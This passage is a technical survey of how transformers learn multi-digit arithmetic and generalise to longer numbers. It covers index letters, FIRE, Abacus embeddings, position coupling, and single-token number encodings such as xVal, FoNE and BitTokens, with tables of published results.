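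The number of available index letters limits how many digits a number can have, and adding a letter to each digit doubles the number of tokens. Adding two 100-digit numbers takes about 600 tokens instead of 300, which roughly quadruples the computation for attention because it compares tokens in pairs. Abacus embeddings and position coupling, which the next section describes, put similar information into the position embeddings without extra tokens.

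### From 40 digits to 100

Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined reversed numbers and index letters with two changes to the position signal. The first, called FIRE, adds a learned amount to the attention between a token at position i and an earlier one at position j:

b(i, j) = f( log(c(i − j) + 1) / log(c · max(L, i) + 1) )

Here f is a small network, and c and L are numbers the model learns. The distance i − j is never larger than i, so the fraction stays between 0 and 1 however long the text is. The second change replaces the consecutive position numbers used in training with random ones from a much wider range, kept in increasing order, so that the model has already trained on high positions before it is tested.

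In one study, a transformer with 25 million parameters was trained on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right, at 2.5 times the longest training length. The highest ratio of test length to training length in the earlier work the study lists was 1.5.

Each part of the recipe mattered, but some parts helped only in combination with others. Without index letters, no position signal allowed extrapolation to longer numbers, and FIRE did poorly even on 40-digit sums. With digits in the usual order, FIRE was accurate up to about 60 digits, after which its accuracy declined. Random positions helped FIRE but harmed another position signal, KerpleLog. Random spaces slightly helped KerpleLog and the widely used rotary signal but made FIRE much worse.

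The range of training lengths had a large effect too.

| Longest training numbers | Accurate up to | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 1.0 |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 1.25 |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 1.5 |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | 2.5 |

In runs that extrapolated, more than 90% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and errors were about as common with carries as without. The model had evidently learned to align digits and carry, but made occasional mistakes.

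But the result depended heavily on chance. Ten runs that differed only in their random starting weights all learned the training lengths perfectly, but their accuracy on 100-digit sums ranged from near-perfect to almost zero. Changing only the order of the training examples also caused large differences, although some starting weights did well with every order. Accuracy on long numbers also rose and fell during a single run. Since these models perform equally well within the training range, nobody can tell which ones work on longer numbers without testing them on such numbers.

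Making the model larger did not help. A model with 268 million parameters did worse with FIRE than the one with 25 million, while one with 5 million still reached 80% at 100 digits. Weight decay and dropout, two standard methods against overfitting, did not make the results reliable either.

### Later work on the differences between runs

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, examined these differences with hundreds of random seeds. They trained transformers of many sizes on reversed addition with index letters, using numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that extrapolated and one that failed to. The clusters also appeared under a continuous measure of error, so exact-match scoring did not create them. The average score of a few runs can therefore fall between the clusters, where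 individual runs hardly ever score.

The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, until most runs succeeded. Single-layer models never extrapolated at any width. The improvement with size seems to conflict with the finding that size doesn't help, but Zhao and colleagues tested only five digits beyond the training range, not sixty. They also had enough runs to detect a gradual change in the success rate, which would be easy to miss with five or ten runs.

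Training on related tasks can help models add longer numbers, but this ability remains fragile. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models were trained on reversed sums of up to 16 digits and on simpler versions of addition, such as adding without carries, with up to 32 digits. Some then added numbers of 17 to 32 digits correctly, but results varied widely across five sets of starting weights, even with identical training data.

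Changing the architecture can reduce the variation between seeds. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026) tested recurrent models, which process a sequence while updating an internal memory, at twice their training length. Adding an attention layer reduced the standard deviation across seven seeds from 22 percentage points to 8. The average rose only from 69% to 71%, because the two weakest runs improved while several of the stronger ones got worse.

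*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) extends a model's training range gradually, without supplying correct answers for the longer problems. The model first learned reversed addition with up to 16 digits. In each later round, it answered 50,000 problems one digit longer than before and then trained on its own answers. It reached near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits without index letters or a special position signal. Because the model extrapolated by only one digit per round and had trained on almost every length up to 100 by the end, this result differs from going from 40 digits to 100 in one step.

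## Place value in the position embeddings

In May 2024, two groups independently labeled each digit's column through the position IDs, which the model already receives, instead of index letters. Digits with the same place value then share an ID and therefore a position embedding, so the model doesn't have to learn which digits belong together. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, call their version Abacus embeddings, and Cho and colleagues call theirs position coupling.

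### Unfamiliar positions and unfamiliar distances

A model that learns a separate vector for each position has no usable vector for a new position, as *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) points out. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) shows the effect in a small transformer trained on sequences of at most 16 tokens to output, at each position, the token from three places earlier. With learned position vectors, the model stayed accurate at the trained positions but dropped to chance beyond them, so its overall accuracy at 48 tokens was 37%. With rotary position embeddings (RoPE), whose signal depends only on the distance between tokens, overall accuracy at 48 tokens was 100%.

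That task always uses the same distance, while the distance between the units digits of two numbers being added grows with their length, from 4 tokens in 653 + 049 to 101 tokens for two 100-digit numbers. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, tested unfamiliar distances separately from unfamiliar lengths by keeping the length of the text fixed. Their transformers learned to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, and accuracy fell at other delays. Models with RoPE did worst, and models with no explicit position signal did best.

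Digits in the same column share an ID, so the difference between their IDs is 0 however long the numbers are. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) also argues for building this kind of regularity into the model. Its addition models with ordinary learned position embeddings failed as soon as the numbers grew from five digits to six.

### One ID for each column

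Position coupling pads the numbers with zeros and reverses only the answer, so 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653+049=2070. The table compares ordinary position IDs with coupled ones, which arbitrarily start at 6.

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ID | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Coupled ID | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

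The units digits 3, 9 and 2 all have ID 8, the tens digits have ID 7 and the hundreds digits have ID 6. The last 0, which is the answer's thousands digit, has its own ID because neither number being added has a thousands digit. The plus and equals signs share ID 9, and the symbols that mark the start and end of the example have ID 0.

A program outside the model assigns these IDs, including those of answer digits the model hasn't written yet. It can do this because zero-padding fixes the length of the answer in advance.

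Abacus embeddings use no padding, and all three numbers are reversed. The same sum becomes 356+94=207.

| Token | 3 | 5 | 6 | + | 9 | 4 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus ID | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each digit's ID is its position counted from the start of the number. These IDs match place value only because the numbers are written with the units digit first. In the usual order, the 6 in 653 and the 4 in 49 would both have ID 1, although the 6 is in the hundreds place and the 4 is in the tens place.

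Cho and colleagues describe Abacus and position coupling as almost identical apart from the format. In practice, the Abacus program only has to find each run of digits and count along it, whereas position coupling requires someone to specify, for each task, which parts of the text correspond.

### Random starting offsets

Like index letters, the IDs in both methods start at a random point during training, so that short numbers also train the vectors that only long numbers would otherwise use. With Abacus embeddings, this works as follows:

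1. For each batch of training examples, the program draws a whole number β from 1 to k, with equal probability. By default, k is 100.
2. It numbers the digits of every number in the batch β, β + 1, β + 2 and so on. If β is 57, the digits of 356 get the IDs 57, 58 and 59, and those of 94 get 57 and 58.
3. The model trains on these sums, which adjusts the vectors for the IDs in use. Other draws of β train other vectors, although the numbers are just as short.
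4. In testing, β is always 1. A 100-digit number then uses IDs 1 to 100, and training has already adjusted all of these vectors.

The model has still never processed a number with 100 consecutive IDs. But each step of column addition needs only one column and the carry from its neighbour, and training has included every pair of neighbouring IDs up to 100. The random start also lets any of the first k IDs mark the units column, so the model can't learn a method that depends on particular IDs.

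This extends the range of the learned vectors, but the range is still limited. If the longest training numbers have L digits, their digits can have IDs up to k + L − 1. With k = 100 and L = 20, that is 119, although a 21-digit answer can use ID 120. A 500-digit number would need hundreds of untrained vectors. A larger k raises the limit but spreads the same amount of training over more vectors.

The highest IDs are also trained the least. In a 20-digit number, ID 60 occurs with twenty different values of β, from 41 to 60, while ID 119 occurs only when β is 100. McLeish and colleagues found that models had trouble with the highest IDs, such as 214 in a model with k = 175 and training numbers of up to 40 digits, and they expect longer training to solve this. By the formula above, 214 is the highest ID that those training numbers could use.

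Position coupling has a similar limit, called max_pos, which is the highest ID in the table of vectors. A sum of two n-digit numbers needs n + 2 IDs: one for each column, one for a possible extra digit in the answer, and one for the plus and equals signs. In their main experiments, Cho and colleagues set max_pos to 202, which allows numbers of up to 200 digits.

Other models used random starts without shared IDs, numbering all the tokens consecutively from a random ID. They did not extrapolate well, even though training had covered all the vectors. So the random start makes the vectors usable, but the model still needs the shared IDs to align the digits.

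### Abacus embeddings up to 120 digits

McLeish and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. Every combination of lengths occurred equally often, and each model trained for one day on a single graphics processor. They tested the models on 100 sums for each combination of lengths up to 100 digits and averaged exact-match accuracy over three runs.

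A standard architecture was 92.9% accurate on sums outside the training range. Adding input injection and looping raised accuracy to 99.1%. Input injection adds the original embeddings to the input of every layer, so later layers can still use the digits directly. Looping runs the same layers more than once. Among models with a total depth of 16 layers, the most accurate ran eight layers twice. It made half as many errors as a model with 16 separate layers and input injection, and had 64 million parameters instead of 122 million.

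To reach 120 digits, McLeish and colleagues raised k to 101. The answer to a 120-digit sum can have 121 digits, and 121 is the highest ID that 20-digit sums can train with this k. All five models they trained got at least 95% of 120-digit sums right, a far more consistent result than with index letters. With larger values of k and longer training numbers, the highest ratio of test length to training length was 6.8, or 204 digits after training on 30. That length is again the limit set by k, which was 175.

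McLeish and colleagues also tested alignment without carrying. The model received two strings of binary digits, with at most one 1 between them, and had to write a string as long as the longer one with any 1 in the same place. Abacus embeddings did much better than the other position signals, which supports the view that they help with alignment. But accuracy was lower than in addition, mainly because the models wrote one zero too many or too few. McLeish and colleagues suspect that long runs of the same digit caused these errors. Qian and colleagues had found that GPT-3 also had difficulty with such runs.

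Abacus models also learned addition and subtraction together and extrapolated on both. Looped models were almost perfect at multiplying numbers of up to 15 digits, but those were the longest in training, so this result is interpolation. Cho and colleagues describe the same models' accuracy on longer multiplications as poor.

The results for sorting lists of numbers are mixed. The models were trained on lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. The table gives the percentage of lists that eight-layer models sorted correctly. FIRE is the distance-based signal from the 100-digit experiments with index letters.

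| Test | FIRE | Abacus | Abacus and FIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of up to 30 digits | 55.32 | 68.63 | 67.28 |
| Lists of up to 30 numbers | 21.35 | 9.67 | 21.11 |
| Both up to 20 | 14.65 | 9.78 | 16.91 |
| Both up to 30 | 3.73 | 2.65 | 4.48 |

In sorting, Abacus embeddings helped with longer numbers but did worse than FIRE with longer lists. The weaker result on longer lists is plausible, because the IDs restart with every number and so don't indicate where a number is in the list. McLeish and colleagues report "superior sorting performance", but Abacus embeddings alone beat FIRE in only one of the four tests.

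Combining Abacus embeddings with FIRE or RoPE matters for general language models because Abacus embeddings apply only to digits, and a model needs another position signal for words. The combination also extended the range beyond what either signal achieved alone. These experiments included no ordinary text, but a later section covers an attempt to add Abacus embeddings to Qwen3, a pretrained model.

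### Position coupling up to 200 digits

Cho and colleagues used much smaller models, most of them with a single layer, and trained them on a million sums. They ran each experiment eight times and counted a length as solved if the median exact-match accuracy was above 95%.

| Longest training numbers | Solved up to | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits | 7 |
| 20 digits | 135 digits | 6.75 |
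| 30 digits | 200 digits | 6.67 |
| 40 digits | 200 digits | 5 |

The last two results are minimums, because max_pos prevented tests beyond 200 digits. In a separate experiment with max_pos at 1003, a one-layer model trained on up to 160 digits was accurate up to 500 digits. Training on up to 40 or 80 digits was not enough to reach 500, so the ratio of about 7 doesn't hold for every training length.

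From each training run, Cho and colleagues kept the version of the model with the lowest error on a validation set of 200-digit sums. The models never trained on these sums, but the selection used information from outside the training range. This could have affected the results, because Zhou, Alon and colleagues had found that accuracy on long numbers rose and fell within a single run.

Cho and colleagues also wrote their own version of index letters, since the original code was not available. Models trained with it on up to 30 digits worked up to 50 digits and failed completely from 70. The method needed a deep model, and one-layer models could not even learn the training examples. This makes sense, because a letter and its digit are separate tokens that the model first has to combine, while position coupling already puts the digit and its ID in the same vector.

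More layers did not help position coupling. After training on numbers of up to 30 digits, models with one to five layers performed about equally well, and six-layer models did slightly worse. The six-layer models were less reliable, but their best runs still reached 200 digits.

The best format depended on model size. One-layer models were nearly perfect with zero-padding and either the answer or all the numbers reversed. With nothing reversed, they made some errors even within the training range, although zero-padding still helped them extrapolate. Six-layer models did better than one-layer models when the format used neither padding nor reversal, but slightly worse when it used both. Cho and colleagues suggest that the plain format requires a more complicated method, which larger models learn more easily. When the task is simple, the extra capacity may let a larger model learn a shortcut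 that works only on the training lengths.

Shared IDs can also be used with RoPE, which rotates each vector that attention compares by an angle proportional to its token's ID, so the comparison depends on the difference between the IDs. Cho and colleagues used shared IDs for these rotations and multiplied the angles by a random whole number from 1 to 5 during training. After training on numbers of up to 40 digits, a 12-layer model extrapolated to about 100 digits. With ordinary IDs, RoPE failed immediately beyond 40 digits.

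### How a single layer can add long numbers

Cho and colleagues prove that a transformer with coupled positions, one layer and two attention heads can add any two numbers up to a certain length. An attention head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer. If the embedding vectors have d entries, with d at least 21, the maximum number of digits is:

2^floor((d − 17)/2) − 2

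For d = 37, this gives 1,022 digits. Adding two entries to the vectors roughly doubles the length, so the length grows exponentially with vector size.

The proof gives explicit weights for such a transformer. In each vector, 17 entries hold the token's value and intermediate results. The rest hold two position codes of P entries each, one for the token's own ID and one for the next higher ID. Each entry of a code is +1 or −1, so P entries can distinguish 2^P different IDs, which is why the length is exponential in P.

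Attention compares two codes by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding up the products. Identical codes score P, and different codes score at most P − 2. The construction multiplies these scores by a large constant, so nearly all attention goes to tokens whose codes match exactly.

The two heads have different tasks. At each step, the first head finds the two digits in the next column and adds them. The second head works out whether the column just finished produced a carry. It finds the three digits with the same ID as the last token written, namely the two digits being added, a and b, and the answer digit c. By the rules of column addition:

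a + b + carry in = c + 10 × carry out

so a + b − c = 10 × carry out − carry in

The difference a + b − c is therefore 9 or 10 if the column produced a carry, and −1 or 0 if it didn't. The second head collects the sum of all three digits, and the rest of the layer can calculate this difference from that sum. The table shows the steps for 653+049=2070, with the IDs from the earlier example.

| Last token | First head (next column) | Second head (a + b − c) | Carry | Next digit |
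|---|---|---|---|---|
| = (ID 9) | 3 + 9 = 12 | 0 (no digits) | 0 | 2 |
| 2 (ID 8) | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 9 − 2 = 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (ID 7) | 6 + 0 = 6 | 5 + 4 − 0 = 9 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 (ID 6) | 0 (no digits) | 6 + 0 − 7 = −1 | 0 | 0 |

Attention produces a weighted average rather than a sum, so both heads also attend to the start symbol, which has the value 0. In the first head, the two digits and the start symbol each get a weight of one third, and multiplying the result by 3 gives the sum of the digits. The start symbol also gives the heads something to attend to when there are no digits left in the next column.

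After attention, the layer's feed-forward network processes each position separately, adding the carry to the first head's sum and keeping the last digit. Since the carry comes from the digit just written, the construction requires the model to write the units digit first.

### Why training may not find this solution

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce errors on short sums. Many other sets of weights also solve those sums.

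According to the theorem, vectors with 512 entries are enough for numbers of about 2^247 digits. The one-layer models in the main comparison had vectors of this size, but after training on numbers of up to 10 digits, they reached only 70 digits. Six-layer models can represent the same solution, because the extra layers could leave the vectors unchanged, but they did slightly worse. In the proof, a formula gives every position code, while the trained models had to learn each of their 202 position vectors from examples.

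Training can still produce attention patterns close to those in the construction. Cho and colleagues trained a one-layer, two-head model on sums of up to five digits and averaged its attention over 10,000 six-digit sums. One head mostly attended to the two digits of the next column, and the other to the three digits of the current column. However, the test sums were only one digit longer than the longest sums in training.

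A second proof shows that a one-layer model can't solve addition without any position information. It receives 653+049= and 356+049= as the same collection of tokens, ending in the same symbol, so it must give both answers the same first digit, but the correct first digits are 2 and 5 when the answers are written in reverse. Cho and colleagues calculated that such a model's accuracy can't exceed 6.2% on three-digit sums and 0.13% on five-digit sums. This limit doesn't apply to deeper models, which can work out some position information from the order they process tokens in.

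### Multiplying by a two-digit number

Shared IDs match addition closely because each digit of the answer depends on the digits in the same column of both numbers, plus a carry. They match multiplication less directly because it combines digits from different columns. In 653 × 49, the tens digit of the answer comes from 5 × 9 + 3 × 4, plus the 2 carried from 3 × 9. Almost every digit of the answer depends on both digits of 49.

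Cho and colleagues tested the case where one number has N digits and the other always has two. They padded and reversed the answer and gave digits in the same place the same position ID, as in addition. One-layer models failed even on the training examples, but models with two or more layers extrapolated to 90 digits after training on up to 40.

They also prove that a two-layer transformer with ten heads in total can solve this task for any N up to 2^floor((d − 34)/6) − 3, provided d is at least 46. In their construction, the first layer identifies the units and tens digits of the short number. The second layer copies these digits, along with the relevant digits of the long number, to the position where the model predicts the next digit of the answer. This works because the short number always has two digits. If both numbers could grow, the number of products in a column would grow too.

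### Predicting or learning the IDs

The methods above rely on a program with the structure of the problem built in. Since 2025, researchers have looked for ways to predict the shared IDs or to learn the alignment from data.

Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, explain why shared IDs help. They prove that an idealised model of attention can generalise to longer inputs under two main conditions. Each new token must depend on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens, and those tokens must lie within a fixed distance of one another. Addition with a reversed answer meets the first condition, since each digit depends on at most five earlier digits in the construction above, but not the second, because the matching digits move further apart as the numbers grow. Position coupling solves this by giving the relevant tokens IDs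 that are close together.

Their method, predictive position coupling, trains the model to predict both the next token and that token's ID at each step. Both then become part of the input for the following step. This is useful when the right ID depends on the content of the problem. One of their tasks gives the model a list of variable assignments and asks it to follow a chain of them from a starting variable. Supplying the correct ID in this task would give away part of the answer.

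With predicted IDs, models extrapolated well on this task to about three times the training length, much better than models using RoPE. Golowich and colleagues did not test addition, where a simple program can already supply the IDs. Their method needs the correct IDs during training, so someone still has to define them for each task.

*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) proposes a way to assess a position signal before training a transformer. The method fits a single attention head to the correct target positions at a short length, then scores from 0 to 1 how well that head finds them at a longer length. The score covers only attention based on position, so a model can still generalise on a task that scores 0 if it finds the right token by its content, as it does with index letters.

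Other methods try to learn the alignment without correct IDs, but in arithmetic they have so far generalized less far to longer numbers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contexualized Equivariant Positional Encoding*, introduce TAPE, which updates each token's position vector at every layer based on the text's content. This could let a model learn to give digits with the same place value similar position vectors. They trained a model with TAPE to add numbers of up to 40 digits and tested it on all combinations of lengths up to 80. Its average accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 27.0% for FIRE and 26.3% for RoPE.

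Much of that accuracy probably comes from interpolation. A quarter of the tested combinations are within the training range, so a model that was perfect there and always wrong elsewhere would score 25%. If TAPE was perfect within the range, its accuracy outside the range was only about 10%. Zhu, Wang and colleagues did not include Abacus embeddings or position coupling in this comparison. TAPE has the advantage of not being specific to arithmetic, and it also improved results on long texts.

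*Position as Probability* (Lee, 2025) describes PRISM, a model that learns how to count token positions. For each token, it keeps a probability for every possible position and updates these probabilities with learned operations that can reset, raise or lower the count. In principle, it could learn to restart the count at each new number, as the Abacus program does.

After training on 10-digit problems, PRISM added and multiplied numbers of more than 30 digits. This ratio of test length to training length is lower than with supplied IDs, but the task was different because the model wrote out its intermediate steps. That made addition outputs more than four times as long, and Lee counted a solution only if every step was right. PRISM still needed a separate model trained from random weights for each task.

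## One vector for a whole number

Position IDs can mark a digit's column, but the model still receives the number as a series of digit tokens. A single-number embedding replaces those tokens with one vector, computed from the number's value using a formula. Every number then takes up one token, regardless of length, and the model has no digits to align.

In most designs, a program first replaces each number in a text with the same placeholder token. It then combines the placeholder's embedding with the vector for the number's value. To write a number, the model predicts the placeholder as it would any other token, and a separate component converts the model's output vector at that position into a value.

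These formulas accept numbers that never occurred in training, and anyone can check with a calculator whether such a number gets a vector of its own. Only a test outside the training range can establish whether a trained network extrapolates, that is, computes correctly with that vector.

### xVal: the value as a length

The simplest formula comes from Golkar, Pettee and colleagues (2023), in *xVal*, who designed it for scientific data:

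e(x) = x · u

Here u is the placeholder's embedding, a single learned vector. The number 2 gets a vector twice as long as the number 1, and −3 gets one three times as long in the opposite direction. A small network called the number head converts the model's output vector into a single value. Training minimises the squared difference between that value and the correct one. A small change in an input number therefore produces a small change in the output, which suits measurements such as temperatures. Whole-number arithmetic needs an extra step to round the output.

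Storing the value as a length causes a problem, because transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard size. This step, layer normalisation, would remove the value completely if the model did not first add a position vector p. Suppose that u and p are at right angles and both have length 1. Then x · u + p has length √(x² + 1), and after rescaling to length 1, the part that points along u is:

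x / √(1 + x²)

| x | Part along u after normalisation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0995 |
| 1 | 0.7071 |
| 5 | 0.9806 |
| 50 | 0.9998 |
| 500 | 0.999998 |

This part grows by about 0.6 when x goes from 0.1 to 1, but by only 0.0002 when x goes from 50 to 500. Exact arithmetic could still recover x, because the part along p keeps shrinking as x grows, but networks calculate with limited precision. Transformers also carry an unnormalised copy of each vector past every layer, so, as Golkar and colleagues note, the value is still available at the output in principle.

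The remedy is to scale all numbers to between −5 and 5 before training. This avoids the flat part of the curve but brings the numbers closer together. If a dataset contains values up to 1,000,000, the program has to divide them by 200,000, so 702 and 703 become 0.00351 and 0.003515. A later value of 2,000,000 would become 10. The formula can encode 10, but the network has never trained on anything above 5, and after normalisation 5 and 10 differ by less than 0.015.

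### Copying a number with xVal

Golkar and colleagues used a copying test to measure how much precision xVal loses. They trained models on short texts that paired names with numbers, then asked the models to repeat one of the numbers. The numbers ranged from −3 to 3, but none in training fell between 0.3 and 0.5. The researchers compared xVal with two text encodings that keep three significant figures. One uses a separate token for each digit, and the other uses a different token for each possible number.

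| Encoding | Two figures right, trained values | Two figures right, 0.3–0.5 | Mean squared error, trained values | Mean squared error, 0.3–0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | 94% | 66.5% | 0.021 | 0.38 |
| One token per number | 99.9% | 34.5% | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| xVal | 55% | 12% | 0.003 | 0.0035 |

With xVal, the model reproduced all three figures only 6% of the time, even though the number was in its input. It still had the smallest squared error because it never missed by much, while the text encodings were usually exact but occasionally far off.

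xVal's drop from 55% to 12% probably doesn't mean that it handled the missing values worse, since its squared error hardly changed. A typical error was about 0.06 in both cases. Getting two figures of 2.1 right allows an error of 0.05, while getting two figures of 0.43 right allows only 0.005.

The same tolerance for small errors affects the arithmetic results. For products of five-digit numbers, Golkar and colleagues report an R² of 0.9958, where 1 would be perfect. The typical error is therefore about 6% of the standard deviation of the correct answers, or more than 100 million if the factors are random five-digit numbers.

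### Gaps inside the training range

Golkar and colleagues call their main generalisation tests "out-of-distribution". In one, the model read the positions of simulated planets over time and had to infer the settings of the simulation. In training, the time step was always 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the size of the first planet's orbit was either exactly 1 or above 1.16. The test used values from the gaps between these training values.

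xVal did best on both quantities. Its mean squared error was 0.00125 for the time step, compared with 0.0047 for the best text encoding, and 0.00016 for the orbit, compared with 0.0041. Most of the text encodings never predicted a value that they had not seen for that quantity in training. On the trained values, however, text encodings were more accurate. One of them had no measurable error on the time step.

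Filling these gaps is interpolation, as defined here. A smooth function fitted at 0.3 and 0.5 will usually give a reasonable value at 0.4, but those points don't constrain it at 8 or 80. The tests therefore don't show whether xVal works beyond the largest value it was trained on.

A later version of the paper widens the range with several learned vectors:

e(x) = Σ tanh(10^i · x) · u_i, summed over i = −k, …, k

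The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat beyond about ±3, so each term responds to a different order of magnitude. With k = 1, the slowest term flattens once x passes about 30. This range is wider than before but still limited, and the extra vectors generally made predictions in the gaps worse.

### FoNE: one circle for each place

A number can also be stored as a set of angles, which normalisation leaves unchanged. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, took this idea from the waves that *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports in the number embeddings of ordinary models. Their formula turns a number x into a point on a circle:

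φ(x, T) = (cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T))

The point goes around the circle once every T numbers. The code for a whole number of up to m digits has m such points, with T = 10, 100 and so on up to 10^m. Decimals need more circles, with periods of 1, 0.1 and so on. Each digit takes up two entries of the vector because each point has two coordinates. The table shows the code for 372 with three circles.

| Period T | Turns (372/T) | Angle | Code (cos, sin) | Remainder after division by T |
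|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37.2 | 72° | (0.309, 0.951) | 2 |
| 100 | 3.72 | 259.2° | (−0.187, −0.982) | 72 |
| 1000 | 0.372 | 133.92° | (−0.694, 0.720) | 372 |

Whole turns don't change the angle, so only the fraction after the decimal point matters. Dividing the angle by 360° and multiplying by T gives the remainder in the last column. These remainders give a units digit of 2, a tens digit of (72 − 2)/10 = 7, and a hundreds digit of (372 − 72)/100 = 3.

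The circle with period 1000 already determines the whole number, but only if the network can measure angles very precisely. On that circle, 372 and 373 are 0.36° apart, compared with 36° on the circle with period 10.

To read a number from the output vector, the program takes two entries for each digit and compares them with ten fixed points, spaced 36° apart on a circle, that stand for the digits 0 to 9. It picks the digit whose point matches best. Training treats each digit as a separate choice among ten options and averages the losses across digits.

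The model can't output the same code it receives as input. In 379, the tens circle is at 284.4°, because the 9 moves it past 252°, the fixed point for 7. That is closer to 288°, the fixed point for 8, so copying the input code would give 8. The network first has to remove the influence of the lower digits. It also produces all the digits in one step, so it doesn't have to choose which digit to write first, but it also can't use one written digit to find the next.

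### FoNE's accuracy and data savings

Zhou, Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on addition, subtraction and multiplication, using an architecture based on Llama 3.2. When adding numbers with three digits on each side of the decimal point, a FoNE model with about 38 million parameters reached 99% accuracy after 6,400 examples. Models that used ordinary subword tokens or one token per digit needed 409,600 examples, 64 times as many. With 51,200 examples, the FoNE model made no errors.

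FoNE was the only encoding to reach 100% accuracy on addition, subtraction and multiplication in tests with more than 100,000 examples. The multiplication tasks used whole numbers of up to three or four digits. FoNE also shortens the input. The numbers in a typical table from a question-answering dataset take about 149 tokens, compared with 330 when each digit has its own token.

In all these tasks, the test numbers had no more digits than the training numbers, so the results measure interpolation. They show that a network can learn to compute with the code very accurately and from few examples.

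### The largest period

With 1000 as the largest period, FoNE gives 1372 the same code as 372. The extra thousand adds exactly 100 turns to the first circle, 10 to the second and 1 to the third, so both numbers have the angles 72°, 259.2° and 133.92°. Signal engineers call this aliasing. The network can't learn to tell the two numbers apart, because it receives identical vectors for them. A three-digit output couldn't express 1372 either.

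A fourth circle with period 10,000 separates 372 from 1372, putting them at about 13.4° and 49.4°. The formula can now encode every whole number up to 9999. But if the training numbers stop at 999, training covers only angles from 0° to about 36° on the new circle. The angle for 1372 is outside that range, where the network's behaviour was never corrected. A larger period would make the range covered in training even smaller.

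The network has to learn each circle separately because each has its own entries in the vector, just as it has to learn the place markers 10e5 and 10e6 separately. FoNE's formula always uses the first circle for the units digit, so it has no equivalent of the random starting points in Abacus embeddings and position coupling.

Some later encoders add a second signal for size. Barman and colleagues, for example, combine circles with periods of up to 10^12 with a learned vector computed from the number's logarithm. This signal can distinguish 372 from 1372 even when the circles can't, but a network still has to learn how to handle its unfamiliar values.

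### Nine requirements for a number vector

In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) set out nine requirements for an encoding of this kind. They use these requirements to criticise xVal and FoNE and to design an alternative, BitTokens. The table gives their verdicts.

| Requirement | Meaning | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
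|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token efficiency | One token per number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uniqueness | One code per value, and the reverse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Structure | Codes reflect order and distance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale | The code covers the desired range and precision | No | Yes | Yes |
| Normalisation | The value survives layer normalisation | Only after scaling to [−5, 5] | Yes | Yes |
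| Numerical stability | The code works in low-precision arithmetic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | Similar values have similar codes | Yes | Yes | Not strictly |
| Robustness | Decoding tolerates noise | No verdict | Yes | Yes |
| Arithmetic | A network can learn the basic operations | No | Not multiplication | Yes |

FoNE is marked "yes" for uniqueness, but its encodings are unique only for numbers below its largest period. The list of nine requirements also omits extrapolation, so an encoding could meet all of them and still be useless to a network on numbers larger than those in its training data.

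### Why circles suit addition

Kreitner and colleagues' main objection to FoNE is about multiplication, but their argument starts with addition, which the circles handle well. To add two numbers, a network only has to add their angles on each circle, as the table shows for 653 + 49.

| Period | Angle of 653 | Angle of 49 | Sum of the angles | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 108° | 324° | 432°, the same as 72° | 2 |
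| 100 | 190.8° | 176.4° | 367.2°, the same as 7.2° | 2 |
| 1000 | 235.08° | 17.64° | 252.72° | 702 |

Each circle gives the right remainder without information from the others, so no carry passes between them. A network can perform the rotation with a few multiplications, because the cosine and sine of a sum of two angles follow from the cosines and sines of the two angles.

The network still has to handle carries when it outputs digits. The sum 653 + 46 = 699 ends at 251.64° on the largest circle, and 653 + 47 = 700 ends at 252°, so the hundreds digit has to change from 6 to 7 over a difference of 0.36°. The network also needs the smaller circles to get this digit right reliably. FoNE's perfect scores show that small networks can learn this for six-digit numbers.

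### Why they don't suit multiplication

On the circle with period 100, adding 49 to any number turns it by 176.4°. When multiplying by 49, the size of the turn depends on the number. Multiplying 1 gives 49, a turn of 172.8°, and multiplying 2 gives 98, a turn of 345.6°.

Long multiplication combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other. If the digits are k_i and l_j, counted from the units, the total for column t before carrying is:

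Σ k_i · l_j, summed over all i and j with i + j = t

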